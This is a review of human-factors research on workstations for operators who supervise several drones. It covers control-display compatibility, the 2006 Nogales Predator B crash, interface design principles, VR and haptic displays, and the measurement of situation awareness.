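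They attribute the differences mainly to Worringham and Beringer's visual field principle, which holds that what counts as left or right depends on where the operator is looking. FORT includes this idea only as a separate penalty for a display that isn't straight ahead. It assumes that moving a display to one side makes every combination of control and picture harder by the same amount. In Hoffmann and Chan's data, the display's position apparently changed which combinations people expected. Small and colleagues had said they would revise the penalties if such evidence appeared.

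Hoffmann and Chan point out that their penalties reflect only the strength of people's expectations, so the test neither confirms nor refutes FORT's other penalties, such as the one for depth. A designer can still use the model to spot arrangements that reverse left and right. Using it to choose between arrangements with scores of 2 and 3 is much riskier, especially if a screen is off to the side, as at least one probably would be with four video feeds and a map.

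### Turning the video to match the map

FORT's penalties are points on a scale, so a designer can't tell from them how many seconds an operator will lose. Rabe and Hansman measured this lost time in four experiments with 80 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had never operated an unmanned aircraft.

Three of the experiments used a flight simulator. People had 15 seconds to study a satellite picture and a written description of a target. They then flew one aircraft in a circle around the area while they found the target in the video and kept the camera on it. From time to time a light blinked, and they had to squeeze a trigger. Soon afterwards a red asterisk representing the suspect moved away across the video, and they reported its compass direction.

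In some flights the video turned as the aircraft circled, as it does on a real system. In others, software kept north at the top of the video. The table gives the estimated time this saved at the median.

| Experiment | People | Displays kept north-up | Time saved in reporting direction | Time saved in finding the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | Video | 0.30 s | No reliable saving |
| 1 | 36 | Video and aircraft display | 0.51 s | 0.71 s |
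| 3 | 16 | Video and aircraft display | 0.27 s | 0.55 s |
| 4 | 16 | Video | 0.56 s | 0.82 s |

The aircraft display showed how the aircraft was banking. Experiment 4 gives the clearest evidence about the video, because only the video turned and every version of it had a north arrow. The savings of 0.56 and 0.82 seconds are therefore in addition to any time the arrow saved.

An operator who switches between four cameras would have to find their bearings again at every switch, so the extra half second would recur each time. The effect on mistakes may be more important. In experiment 1, with the video north-up, wrong directions fell from 6% of answers to 1%, and wrong targets from 22% to 15%. Rabe and Hansman didn't test these differences statistically, but experiments 3 and 4 also had fewer mistakes with the video north-up.

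The north arrow helped much less. In experiment 1, people reported a direction 0.16 seconds faster with it, but it had no measurable effect on how fast or how accurately they found the target. People said afterwards that they had ignored the arrow and looked for landmarks they remembered from the satellite picture.

Experiment 2 followed this up without the simulator. Twelve people saw two copies of the same aerial image side by side, one of them rotating, and clicked on the place in the still copy that matched a mark on the rotating one. They had no time to study the image beforehand. Here the arrow did help, by an estimated 2.4 seconds. Aligning the images helped far more, by 14.8 seconds according to Rabe and Hansman. Their analysis also lists a baseline time of only 7.6 seconds, so the ranking is more credible than the 14.8-second figure. An arrow is probably most useful to operators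 who haven't had time to study the scene.

Removing a display could also help. In experiment 4, a curved line on the map predicted the aircraft's path and showed how it was banking, and people said they never used the separate aircraft display. Removing that display still made them 0.06 seconds faster at reporting a direction and 0.35 seconds faster at finding the target. In experiment 3, merging all the displays into one made no reliable difference to either time.

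Aligning the video barely improved flying. In Experiment 4, people kept closer to the circle with the aligned video, but by less than 1% of the circle's radius, and one very bad flight with the unaligned video accounted for part of that difference.

Rabe and Hansman limit their conclusions to the time an aircraft spends watching a target, and don't recommend the same displays for take-off or landing. Each flight lasted only a few minutes, so problems that build up over hours would not have appeared. In the walker search, if C's camera looks across the hillside instead of down on it, a north-up picture will show the trees upside down whenever C faces south. That might make it harder to recognise a person. A designer could keep the ordinary video for searching and rotate it only when the operator wants to match it to the map.

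### Did people rotate the picture at all?

If people match a video to a map by mental rotation, they should take longer when the video is further from north-up. In experiment 1, each extra degree at the start of a flight added about 0.017 seconds to the time people took to find the target, or about three seconds for a video that began upside down. The effect was similar in experiment 2. But in experiments 3 and 4, the starting angle made no reliable difference to how fast people found the target or reported a direction.

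This result means little for reporting a direction because the suspect ran at various points during the flight, when the picture had already turned away from its starting angle. Finding the target is a fairer test because people did it first, before the picture had turned far.

Rabe and Hansman suggest that people used a different method in the later experiments. The descriptions in experiment 1 could be complicated, so people may have mentally rotated a whole arrangement of buildings and roads. In experiments 3 and 4, the target was always a car approaching a junction from the north, south, east or west, so people needed only one compass direction. This can't be the whole explanation, because mentally rotating even one direction should take longer at larger angles. Perhaps people found the N on the screen and counted quarter-turns from it. West is a quarter-turn anticlockwise from north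 however the picture is turned, so counting should take about the same time at any angle.

The analysis may also have failed to detect an effect of angle. A north-up video always starts at an angle of zero, so it is hard to separate the benefit of aligning the video from the benefit of a small angle. Rabe and Hansman acknowledge that in experiment 1, some of the benefit attributed to a small angle may have come from alignment. The reverse may have happened in experiments 3 and 4, which had fewer than half as many people. The analysis also tested for a straight-line effect, which would be harder to detect if times fell again near 180 degrees, as Small and colleagues expect. Comparing only the flights with unaligned video, angle by angle, would give a clearer answer.

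Research on hand movements gives another reason to doubt that people always use mental rotation. *Misalignment Effect Function Measurement for Oblique Rotation Axes* examines how people move a control by hand when the display is misaligned with it. For misalignments below 65 degrees, a simple geometric rule for aiming at the target accounts for the paths their hands took, without any mental rotation. The rule also predicted, unexpectedly, that misalignment causes more difficulty when the required movement is shorter, and an experiment confirmed this. FORT could not have predicted this effect because it does not take into account how far the operator has to move.

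## How should a workstation for several vehicles be laid out?

An operator has to know what a control does as well as which way it moves things. A lever with two functions contributed to the loss of a Predator B, a larger relative of the Predator, near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006. US Customs and Border Protection was using the aircraft to watch the Mexican border at night. It crashed within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

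### One lever with two jobs

The control station had two almost identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. If the pilot's console froze, the pilot could transfer control of the aircraft to the second one. Both consoles had a "condition lever", whose function depended on what the console was doing at the time:

| Lever position | Console flying the aircraft | Console operating the camera |
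|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, so a pilot who transferred control without first pushing the lever forward would shut off the engine.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007) reports that the pilot's screen went blank and came back with its data frozen. The checklist called for a pilot in each seat and for matching the levers before transferring control, but the pilot was in a hurry and skipped it. Control passed to the second console at 3:32:57, with the lever still in the middle. An engine-out warning appeared four seconds later. Two minutes after that, the station lost contact with the aircraft.

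The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, explains why the pilot didn't recognise the problem in time. The second console's main display was not showing engine data, because camera operators don't use that data. A lower display showed the fault among several other warnings, in no order of priority. An alarm sounded, but the station used one tone for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had failed. A pilot on board would probably have noticed the engine stop.

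The pilot saw only that the aircraft was losing height, and suspected that the second console had frozen too. The crew cut the radio link so that the aircraft would climb to 15,000 feet and follow a preset route. But with its engine stopped, it could only descend, until hills blocked the radio signal. To save battery power, it had also switched off the satellite equipment that the automatic engine restart depended on. An instructor who should have been in the station arrived after the crew had cut the link and said the controls were in the wrong positions.

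The board formally cited the skipped checklist and the absent instructor as causes, and poor maintenance, weak oversight and repeated console freezes as contributing factors. The station's log recorded 16 freezes in under five months, two of them just before this flight. The pilot had 519 hours on an earlier Predator but only 27 on this model, which had an extra lever, and had not completed the training on handovers.

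That statement omits the lever's design, though the board wrote in its letter that giving one lever two functions can cause an unintended shutdown. The design probably deserves more of the blame. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar Coast Guard aircraft also stopped after its crew switched positions, though that crew restarted it. Carrigan, Long and colleagues argue in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash* that designers should expect operators to make mistakes, and that the station should block a transfer when the levers don't match. The board knew of a proposal for such a lockout but could not get enough detail to evaluate it.

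A few months later, a pilot in Nevada lost another Predator by pressing the wrong switch. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released*, the pilot meant to retract the landing gear but shut off the engine. *Applying the proximity compatibility and the control-display compatibility principles to engineering design* recommends making controls easy to tell apart, which might have prevented that accident. It would have helped less at Nogales, where the pilot failed to move a lever that needed to be moved.

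In the walker search, the same problem could arise with a single console if one physical throttle controlled whichever aircraft the operator had selected. An operator who slowed A down and then selected B would slow B down too, unless the software ignored the throttle until its position matched B's speed. Setting each aircraft's speed on the screen would avoid the problem, because no throttle position would carry over.

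### Three theories of layout

Wickens and Carswell (1995), in *The Proximity Compatibility Principle*, say that displays needed for the same task or mental operation should be close together "in perceptual space". Displays can be close in this sense if they are physically near each other, share a colour or form part of one object. Carswell (1988), in *Graphical Information Processing*, states the other half of the hypothesis, that separating displays should help when people don't need to combine them.

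For the operator in the hills, this suggests giving C's video a red border and C's map symbol the same red, and drawing the software's possible sightings on both. The principle doesn't determine where to put the battery levels, because the operator needs C's level near C's other readings to find out what is wrong with C, but needs all four levels side by side to decide which aircraft to send to a distant valley. Porat and colleagues' redesigned health panels, which put all the aircraft together, helped operators notice faults but not find their source. A designer may have to provide both groupings, even though this duplicates some readings.

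Visual momentum is how easily people keep their bearings when they switch between views. In the 1980s, the researcher David Woods brought the idea into display design from work on film. A film editor can help the audience follow a cut by showing the whole room first, or by keeping a familiar object in both shots. A workstation designer can help operators in similar ways, with an overview that stays visible, landmarks that appear in both views, and gradual transitions.

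One such aid is a camera footprint, an outline on the map of the ground that a camera can see. Over flat ground,

distance ahead of the aircraft = height ÷ tan(angle below the horizontal).

If C is 300 m up and its camera has a 30-degree field of view and is tilted 45 degrees down, the bottom of the picture shows ground 173 m ahead and the top shows ground 520 m ahead. The footprint is a trapezium about 180 m wide at the near end and 310 m at the far end. A shape halfway up the picture is 300 m ahead, but an operator who averaged the top and bottom distances would guess about 346 m. The footprint saves the operator this calculation and also shows which way the camera is facing. In hilly country, the software needs a terrain model to draw it correctly.

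Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design for industrial plants. Designers start from the limits on what an operator can do and show them directly on the display, so that the operator can see which actions are possible even in a situation nobody planned for.

Take aircraft B's battery. A percentage tells the operator little about whether B can reach a given valley and get home. Suppose B can fly another 15 km, after allowing for a reserve, and is 3 km from its landing site. It can reach any place for which

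distance from B to the place + distance from the place to the landing site ≤ 15 km.

On the map, these places fill an ellipse with B and the landing site as its foci. B could fly 6 km further directly away from home, since the return flight would then be 9 km. If the software shades the ellipse, the operator can see at once whether a valley is inside it. The ellipse would shrink as the battery ran down, and software that did not account for a headwind would draw it too large.

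The Nogales letter also reports that pilots did not know the route their aircraft would first take if the radio link failed, or what would happen if its altitude setting was wrong. One pilot entered an altitude at take-off and didn't raise it when the aircraft moved to an area that needed a higher one. A map that showed the route and highlighted where it was too low would have given the pilot a better chance of noticing. Carrigan and colleagues would go further and have the software update the altitude itself.

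Designers have also applied the ecological approach to multi-aircraft stations. *Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness* (Roldán, Peña-Tapia and colleagues, 2017) lists a 2014 design by Fuchs and colleagues for one operator and four aircraft.

The information that the three theories call for may not all fit comfortably on the map. Showing the footprints, reachable areas and sightings of all four aircraft would cover much of it, and irrelevant marks make relevant ones harder to find. A sensible compromise might be to show all four footprints continuously but only the selected aircraft's reachable area.

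### Switching from one camera to another

When the operator switches from A's video to C's, the compass direction at the top of the picture may change, which by itself caused a delay of about half a second in Rabe and Hansman's experiments. The terrain and the job may also change. *Get-in-the-Zone (GITZ) Transition Display Format* (Lefebvre, Wright and colleagues, 2008) describes two further difficulties. The operator must work out what is going on in the new place, and information from the old one may interfere. For example, an operator who has been looking for a red jacket with A may keep looking for red after switching to C, even though C is checking for an abandoned tent.

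Lefebvre and colleagues, at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, replaced the sudden cut between videos with an animation. The old video fades into a computer-drawn version of the same scene. The viewpoint then flies out, travels to the new location and flies in, and the drawing fades into the new video. Landmarks and threats stay highlighted throughout. After two small studies to refine the animation, they tested it in a simulation with four aircraft.

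Participants said they were more aware of the situation with the animation, but they did no better on a test of that awareness during the mission. They were only slightly faster at finding and marking targets, but they were more likely to move the camera in the right direction at first and moved it a shorter distance overall. Their performance on other tasks didn't suffer.

This pattern fits visual momentum fairly well. The animation shows where the new view is in relation to the old one, and camera movements are the measure that depends most on knowing this. The animation doesn't show what C was doing, which may be why the awareness test showed no gain. It also lasts several seconds, which is a long time for an operator who needs to act at once.

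A display could deal with the missing information separately. In *Modified Cooper Harper Scales for Assessing Unmanned Vehicle Displays*, Donmez, Cummings and colleagues count it as a fault if a display doesn't highlight the state of a resumed task and what changed while the operator was away. They compare this to interrupted checklists on airliners, which have led pilots to take off without lowering the flaps and crash. In the walker search, a short note beside C's video could list events since the operator last looked, such as two new possible sightings and a completed circle.

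### Adding computer graphics to the video

The animation uses synthetic vision, which draws a scene from stored terrain data and the vehicle's reported position. Designers can also use synthetic vision while the operator watches a single feed, by adding labels to the video or surrounding it with drawn terrain.

Labels could mark a path, a cliff edge or the boundary of the area already searched. In *Simulation assessment of synthetic vision system concepts for UAV operations* (Calhoun, Draper and colleagues, 2006), participants in a simulation moved a camera to find and mark targets. The results suggested that with labels, situation awareness was better, workload was lower and marking was faster.

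Surrounding the video with terrain eases the keyhole effect. In *'Picture-in-Picture' Augmentation of UAV Workstation Video Display*, Ruff, Lefebvre and colleagues (2007) report that people were better at finding landmarks this way. The result agrees with an earlier study, which also found that awareness improved.

In *Comparing Situation Awareness for Two Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Human Interface Approaches*, Drury, Richer and colleagues tested a similar display on a task much like the walker search. Twelve people watched simulated footage from an aircraft looking for lost hunters and marked each hunter on a paper map. They did this once with plain video and once with the video laid over matching terrain, seen from behind the aircraft. Their marks were off by an average of 54 mm with the terrain and 66 mm without it.

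The difference was statistically significant but depended heavily on a few people. Drury and colleagues counted each unmarked hunter as an error of 125 mm, half the width of the map. One participant marked no hunters with the plain video and so scored 125 mm, compared with 84 mm with the terrain. That person and one other account for more than half of the net gain, while four of the twelve participants were more accurate with plain video. Even with the terrain, participants gave only 3.9 out of 7 when asked whether they always knew where the aircraft was in relation to the hunters. The display seems to help people who would otherwise be lost, but it doesn't make the task easy.

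All of these displays can mislead if the drawing and the video don't line up. A 2-degree error in the camera's reported direction moves a label about 35 m sideways at 1 km, which could put a path on the wrong side of a stream. Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that drawn terrain could help when the video link is poor. But the aircraft's reported position may also be out of date then, and the terrain will look just as clear when it is drawn in the wrong place. The display should therefore show how old its data is, especially since the Nogales station gave no explicit message when its data froze.

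### Immersion and prediction with two drones

Roldán and colleagues compared four displays for supervising two drones. Twenty-four people aged 21 to 34, most of them undergraduates, watched recordings of indoor missions in which the drones put out simulated fires and followed a ground robot that stood in for an intruder. Each person used one conventional display and one in virtual reality.

The conventional display had a map and a panel of information about one drone at a time. In virtual reality, people stood in a life-size copy of the room and could jump from place to place. Each drone had a floating sign showing its battery level and current task, and made a rotor sound that was louder when the person was closer to it.

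Each type of display also had a predictive version. Roldán and colleagues trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, on an operator's ratings of how important each drone was at a given moment and how much danger it was in. The conventional display used the predictions to select a drone automatically and show warnings. In virtual reality, a spotlight followed the more important drone, and smoke surrounded one in danger.

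The researchers used a method called SAGAT, pausing each mission twice to ask participants where the drones were, what they were doing and what they would do next. Participants also rated their workload on a standard questionnaire, the NASA-TLX.

| Display | Awareness (higher is better) | Workload (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 14.91 | 853 |
| Conventional with prediction | 14.33 | 915 |
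| Virtual reality | 16.25 | 638 |
| Virtual reality with prediction | 16.46 | 740 |

Taken together, the two virtual reality displays gave better awareness and lower workload than the two conventional ones, and both differences were statistically significant. Prediction had no reliable effect on either measure. Roldán and colleagues suggest that people needed training to interpret the predictive cues.

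Virtual reality may have done better because of where it displayed information, rather than because it was immersive. With the conventional display, people had to select a drone before they could read its battery level and task, and some complained about this. In virtual reality, signs on the drones showed the same information, in line with the proximity principle. A flat map with labels on both drones might have removed much of the difference, and would have been a fairer comparison.

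The experiment was also small. Roldán and colleagues put its statistical power at 30%, so it had only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect of the size they assumed. Significant results from such experiments tend to overstate the size of an effect. Participants gave no commands, so the results don't show whether someone in virtual reality could both watch and direct the drones. Roldán and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of displays for several aircraft, which suggested that virtual reality glasses improve spatial knowledge but increase workload.

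### A model city for up to fifteen drones

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested larger fleets and let people control them. The system runs on a mixed-reality headset, which adds virtual objects to the wearer's view of the real room. Its main display is a miniature 3D city that the operator can turn and enlarge. The miniature shows the drones, their routes and how much of each building they have inspected. It also outlines the selected drone's camera view, in a 3D version of the footprint.

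Xu and colleagues first tried using only the miniature. Pilots asked for a stable overview and a quick way to check alerts, so the researchers added a small flat map and a text list showing each drone's status. An early version also centred, turned and enlarged the miniature automatically whenever the operator selected a drone. Pilots said this made them lose track of the wider mission, so the miniature moves more gently in the final version.

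Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, then supervised simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes each. The drones inspected five buildings by visiting 532 marked points, mostly on their own. Pilots could reroute a drone or fly it by hand, for example if it lost its GPS signal.

| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
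| Awareness of drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Self-rated workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones while maintaining situation awareness. Their data support 5 better than 10, because awareness of the drones' status fell sharply between 5 and 10 drones and hardly changed beyond 10. However, the averages are rough because there were only six pilots.

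The drop in output per drone at 15 drones was probably less serious than it looks, because the fleet was running out of buildings to inspect. It inspected an average of about 480 of the 532 points. Even if it had inspected every point once, the average would have been only 35.5 per drone, which is less than the smaller fleets achieved. GPS failures also rose with fleet size, so pilots with more drones had more problems to deal with as well as more to watch.

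The pilots' comments are more informative about layout than the scores are. Most pilots put the miniature in front of them, with the camera view above it, the flat map on the left and the status list on the right. They planned with the miniature but used the camera view to steer by hand. One turned to the flat map when unsure how to line up the 3D view. Another switched off the cloud of dots that showed scanned surfaces because it cluttered the display.

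Pilots also used the coloured boundaries around the buildings to judge how close a drone could safely go. Ecological interface design aims to provide this kind of help. Some pilots wanted to group drones by building and give each group a colour. That would apply the proximity principle to groups instead of single drones, and might matter more as fleets grow.

Xu and colleagues tested only the miniature, so their experiment can't show that it is better than a flat map and a list. The pilots liked it but had no other display to compare it with in the same task. A useful next experiment would give pilots the same drones and alerts with and without the miniature.

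### Alerts by sound and touch

An operator studying vehicle C's video can't see a warning about vehicle A on another screen, but can hear one. At Nogales, the alarm failed because the crew couldn't tell from it what was wrong. The board recommended clear visual and audible signals for critical faults, presented in order of urgency.

Donmez and colleagues describe an alert that a ship's crew missed because of its location. In 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* lost its satellite navigation signal soon after leaving Bermuda and began estimating its position instead. The alarm sounded briefly in the chart room, out of the watch officer's earshot, and the only visual sign was small and surrounded by other information. The ship ran aground off Nantucket after about 35 hours at sea.

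Giving each fault on each aircraft its own sound would soon become unmanageable. With four aircraft and six kinds of fault, the operator would have to learn 24 sounds. A simpler design would use sound to indicate how urgent the fault is and which aircraft has it, and show the details on the screen. For instance, warnings about aircraft A could come from the left and warnings about aircraft D from the right.

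Research that Roldán and colleagues review gives this some support. Combining directional sound with visual information improved situation awareness, and vibration could draw people's attention to a warning and its location. The effects on how well people controlled vehicles were less clear. Researchers have continued to test touch, including with a vibrating vest in 2026.

FleetScape plays sounds for warnings and for routine events, such as a drone landing or finishing a surface. One pilot regularly listened for collision and GPS warnings as part of a mental checklist. In an early trial, another pilot wanted the system to report only complex problems. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Roldán and colleagues tested their displays with the sound off, so their results don't show how much the sound helped.

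### Guidelines and standards

Advice on multi-robot displays is fairly consistent. Roldán and colleagues collected recommendations to reduce the amount of information, guide the operator's attention, use maps, and show each robot's position, health and measurements together. Reducing information can conflict with showing everything together, and the list has no order of priority.

Donmez and colleagues rank a display's faults on a scale from 1, for an excellent display, to 10, for one that lacks critical information or provides it too slowly. Controls that make mistakes likely, as at Nogales, score 9. Alerts that fail to attract attention score 8, and poor support for switching between tasks scores 7. Of sixty students who tried the scale after supervising either one simulated aircraft or four ground robots, 86% said it helped them identify faults, and 32% said they could not have found them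 without it. The scale records opinions, so it can miss faults that users haven't encountered; for example, a pilot whose console had never frozen might have given the Nogales station a good score.

Formal standards cover parts of workstation design. MIL-STD-1472, the US Defense Department's human engineering standard, sets requirements for controls, displays and alarms on military equipment in general. NATO's STANAG 4586 is mainly about compatibility, and defines the messages that let one control station work with different types of unmanned aircraft. In Europe, many companies that fly drones must use a risk assessment called SORA. For all but the lowest-risk flights, it requires evidence that someone has evaluated whether the control station suits the people who will use it.

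## What must the operator know, and does measured awareness predict performance?

Designers are advised to show every vehicle's position, health and measurements, but they also have to work out which of these the operator needs to know at a given moment. The field usually does this with a model of situation awareness by Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force. The model, best known from a 1995 paper, has three levels.

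Suppose aircraft A is searching a valley. Its battery is at 40% and loses 2 percentage points a minute. The landing site is six minutes away, and A must land with 10% in reserve.

- Perception (level 1): the operator notices the battery reading and where A is.
- Comprehension (level 2): the operator works out what these mean for the search. The flight home will use 12%, so A must leave when its battery reaches 22%, which is nine minutes from now. The valley needs another 12.
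- Projection (level 3): the operator expects the end of the valley to be unsearched when A leaves, and expects D to have finished its own area by then, so D could take over.

A mistake at one level can cause mistakes at the next. The crew at Nogales perceived that their aircraft was losing height, but thought this was because a console had frozen again. They therefore expected the aircraft to climb once they cut the radio link.

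Designers can use the model to choose what to show by listing the operator's decisions and asking what each one requires at each level. To decide whether D should finish A's valley, the operator needs both aircraft's battery levels, flight times and remaining areas, but not A's motor temperature unless something is wrong with it. A row of battery percentages supports only perception. A line across the valley where A will have to stop would also spare the operator the calculations needed for the other two levels. Porat and colleagues' health labels improved perception without improving comprehension.

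In Endsley's model, goals and experience direct attention, so two operators can learn different things from the same screen. An experienced operator may recognise a familiar pattern at once, while a novice has to hold the separate readings in mind and combine them.

### Is awareness more than a label?

In 1995, the psychologist John Flach warned that situation awareness could become a circular explanation. Investigators infer from a mistake that the operator had lost awareness, then cite that loss to explain the mistake. Saying that the crew at Nogales lost situation awareness, for instance, would add nothing to the facts that the second console hid the engine data and that every fault set off the same alarm. It might also make the crew seem more to blame than the console.

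Saying that an operator lacked situation awareness can have legal consequences. Critics of the concept say that prosecutors of Karl-Heinz Lilgert, a Canadian ferry officer convicted in 2013, successfully argued that he had failed in a duty to maintain it.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had replied to the charge of circularity in 2008, arguing that researchers can compare an operator's beliefs with the true state of the world, and that a measure of awareness can fail by predicting nothing useful. In a simulation, the experimenter knows A's battery level and can ask the operator about it before anything goes wrong. Wickens (2015) endorses the concept in *Situation Awareness* and distinguishes awareness from decision and action. An operator may know that A can't finish the valley and still send the wrong aircraft to replace it, or send the right one by luck.

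This is a good answer for experiments, where researchers can measure awareness and performance separately. It doesn't help much with accidents, because investigators usually have no record of what the operator knew beforehand. It also makes the value of situation awareness as a concept depend on how well measures of it predict performance.

Another objection is that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and displays. Paul Salmon, Neville Stanton and others call this distributed situation awareness. An operator in the walker search may not remember which parts of the hills B has covered, because the map shades them. According to this theory, researchers should study how people and tools together produce the knowledge the job requires, not just the operator's memory.

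In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley replies that a display holds data but isn't aware of anything. She argues that if awareness were spread across the system, it would be enough for the necessary information to be somewhere in it. At Nogales, a lower display showed the engine fault, but the crew still didn't recognise the problem. Her critics say this misreads them, because they are interested in what emerges when people and tools work together, and a warning that nobody takes in would be a failure of that joint work. Both sides would probably want to change the same display. They disagree more about how to test the operator, especially whether the map should be visible during the test.

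Critics also complain that three levels are too tidy for a continuous activity. Operators' expectations determine where they look, and those expectations change with what they see. The levels are hard to separate in the battery example, because knowing that A has nine minutes of searching left is already a kind of prediction. Endsley answers that her model includes a feedback loop, and attributes the criticisms she reviews to misunderstandings of the model. Even so, a researcher who reports separate scores for comprehension and projection has to show that the questions measure the two separately.

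### Freezing the simulation, timing the answers or asking for a rating

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, lists 38 tools for measuring awareness. Three of these tools represent the main choices for a study of vehicle operators.

In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks factual questions. In the walker search, these might include A's battery level (perception), which aircraft is short of time for its area (comprehension) and which one will have to return first (projection). The experimenter then checks the answers against the state of the simulation. The questions have to cover the whole job, or operators will learn which readings to memorise.

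An experimenter can't freeze a real flight, so SAGAT is mostly confined to simulators. It also blanks the screens, so operators have to answer from memory. Someone who looks at the battery panel whenever they need it may fail a question about it and still do the job well. Endsley found no relation between SAGAT scores and working memory across earlier studies, which suggests that the test doesn't simply favour people with good memories. The finding doesn't settle whether the test penalises people for not memorising information they can always check on the display.

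The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids this problem by leaving the simulation running and the displays visible. The experimenter asks one question at a time, and the operator can put off answering until it is convenient. Both accuracy and speed count. An operator who answers in two seconds knew either the answer or exactly where to look, while one who takes ten probably had to search. SPAM suits the distributed theory better because operators get credit for using their displays.

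However, operators who choose when to answer will tend to choose quiet moments, so SPAM may miss the busy ones, when awareness is most likely to suffer. A slow answer can also mean the operator was busy with something else. The questions may also change the awareness they are meant to measure, since a question about A's battery could remind the operator to check it. Six of 15 studies that looked for side effects of SPAM found that it harmed performance or increased workload, compared with none of 11 for SAGAT.

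With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate their own awareness after the task. A common version has ten questions. Three ask how demanding the situation was, four how much attention the operator had available, which SART calls supply, and three how well the operator understood what was happening. The score is

awareness = understanding + supply − demand,

where each term is the sum of its ratings. SART is cheap, doesn't interrupt the task and can follow a real flight.

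Its main weakness is that people can't report what they failed to notice. An operator who missed a possible sighting has no reason to rate their understanding low. Lefebvre and colleagues' animated transitions, for example, raised people's ratings of their own awareness but not their test scores. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, most comparisons have found no significant correlation between SART and tests with factual questions. SART scores are more closely related to people's confidence and to their workload ratings on the NASA-TLX. People may also rate their awareness higher because they have just performed well.

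*Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends SAGAT as current best practice, mainly because researchers have done the most to validate it. There is less evidence that it gives consistent results. In one study of nursing students, the questions' internal consistency ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 means they all measure the same thing.

### A vibrating vest at Cranfield

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, used SART to compare three displays at Cranfield University in England. Eighteen students and research staff, aged 24 to 35, watched either a simulated car in traffic or a simulated drone among other drones. The vehicle drove or flew itself for about ten seconds before a tone sounded and up to three other vehicles headed towards it at 15 metres per second. The drones started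 about 50 metres away, so they needed just over three seconds to reach it.

The three displays were a set of four camera views, a vest with 40 small vibrating motors used with the screens off, and the two combined. A one-second buzz on the back gave the direction of each hazard. In the drone scene, a buzz on the upper chest meant the hazard was above, and one on the abdomen meant it was below. Hazards could appear in eight positions around the car and 14 around the drone. Afterwards, people reported the number, positions and order of the hazards, then filled in SART and the NASA-TLX.

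The table shows the average ratings, on ten-point scales, and the average SART total.

| Scene | Display | Understanding | Supply | Demand | SART total | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Screens | 4.99 | 4.50 | 3.90 | 21.28 | 4.74 |
| Car | Vest | 5.27 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 23.69 | 4.64 |
| Car | Both | 5.88 | 4.72 | 3.70 | 25.45 | 4.81 |
| Drone | Screens | 4.30 | 5.09 | 5.76 | 15.98 | 5.44 |
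| Drone | Vest | 4.95 | 5.17 | 4.67 | 21.52 | 5.53 |
| Drone | Both | 5.09 | 5.50 | 5.26 | 21.52 | 5.79 |

The total is calculated by multiplying each average by its number of questions, then adding the first two products and subtracting the third. For the car with screens only, the total is 3 × 4.99 + 4 × 4.50 − 3 × 3.90 = 21.3. The same calculation for the car with both displays gives 25.4, which confirms the figure in the table, although the paper's text gives that average as 23.69.

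Across both scenes, people rated their awareness higher with the vest, either alone or combined with the screens, than with the screens alone. These differences were statistically significant, and workload did not differ reliably between displays. Wang and colleagues conclude that the vest alone is enough for hazard awareness.

The component ratings make this conclusion less secure. In the drone scene, the vest alone and the combined display have the same total, 21.52. With the combined display, people reported slightly better understanding (adding 0.4 points) and more available attention (adding 1.3), but they also found the situation more demanding (subtracting 1.8). A designer might care about this trade-off between understanding a little more and having an easier task, which the total doesn't show. With only 18 people, differences this small could also be due to chance.

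The comparison between the scenes has a similar problem. With screens only, the total was 5.3 points lower for the drone than for the car. Higher demand ratings lowered it by 5.6 points and lower understanding by 2.1, while higher supply ratings raised it by 2.4. Most of the apparent loss of awareness therefore came from people rating the drone scene as more unstable, complex and variable. The scene was in fact more complex, with hazards at three heights, and recognising that is arguably a sign of good awareness.

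Demand ratings also correlated with workload ratings under all six conditions, at between 0.55 and 0.90. Wang and colleagues take this to support a theory that awareness and workload draw on the same limited attention. A simpler explanation is that the two questionnaires partly measure the same thing. Wang and colleagues themselves cite a study of control room operators in which demand and supply ratings grouped with workload but understanding did not. That makes understanding the most useful component, and it was also the only one that varied reliably with the display. People understood more with both displays than with the screens alone, but the vest by itself made no significant difference.

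People described the hazards after every trial, which could have provided a better check, but Wang and colleagues do not report how accurate those descriptions were. So it is possible that people with the vest felt well informed because they had only three buzzes to remember.

The screens may also have put people at a disadvantage in the drone scene, where the cameras faced forwards, backwards, up and down. If each camera covered 120 degrees, as the car's did, and the upper and lower ones pointed straight up and down, a drone approaching directly from the left or right at the same height would have been outside all four views, though the vest could still have signalled it.

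For the walker search, the largest gap in this evidence is that participants watched one vehicle at a time and a tone announced every hazard. In the search, the operator has to notice trouble with aircraft A while studying video from aircraft C. A vest might be especially good for this, but it would have to indicate which aircraft was in trouble as well as where the danger was. The simple code that participants learned in eight to ten minutes might not be able to convey both.

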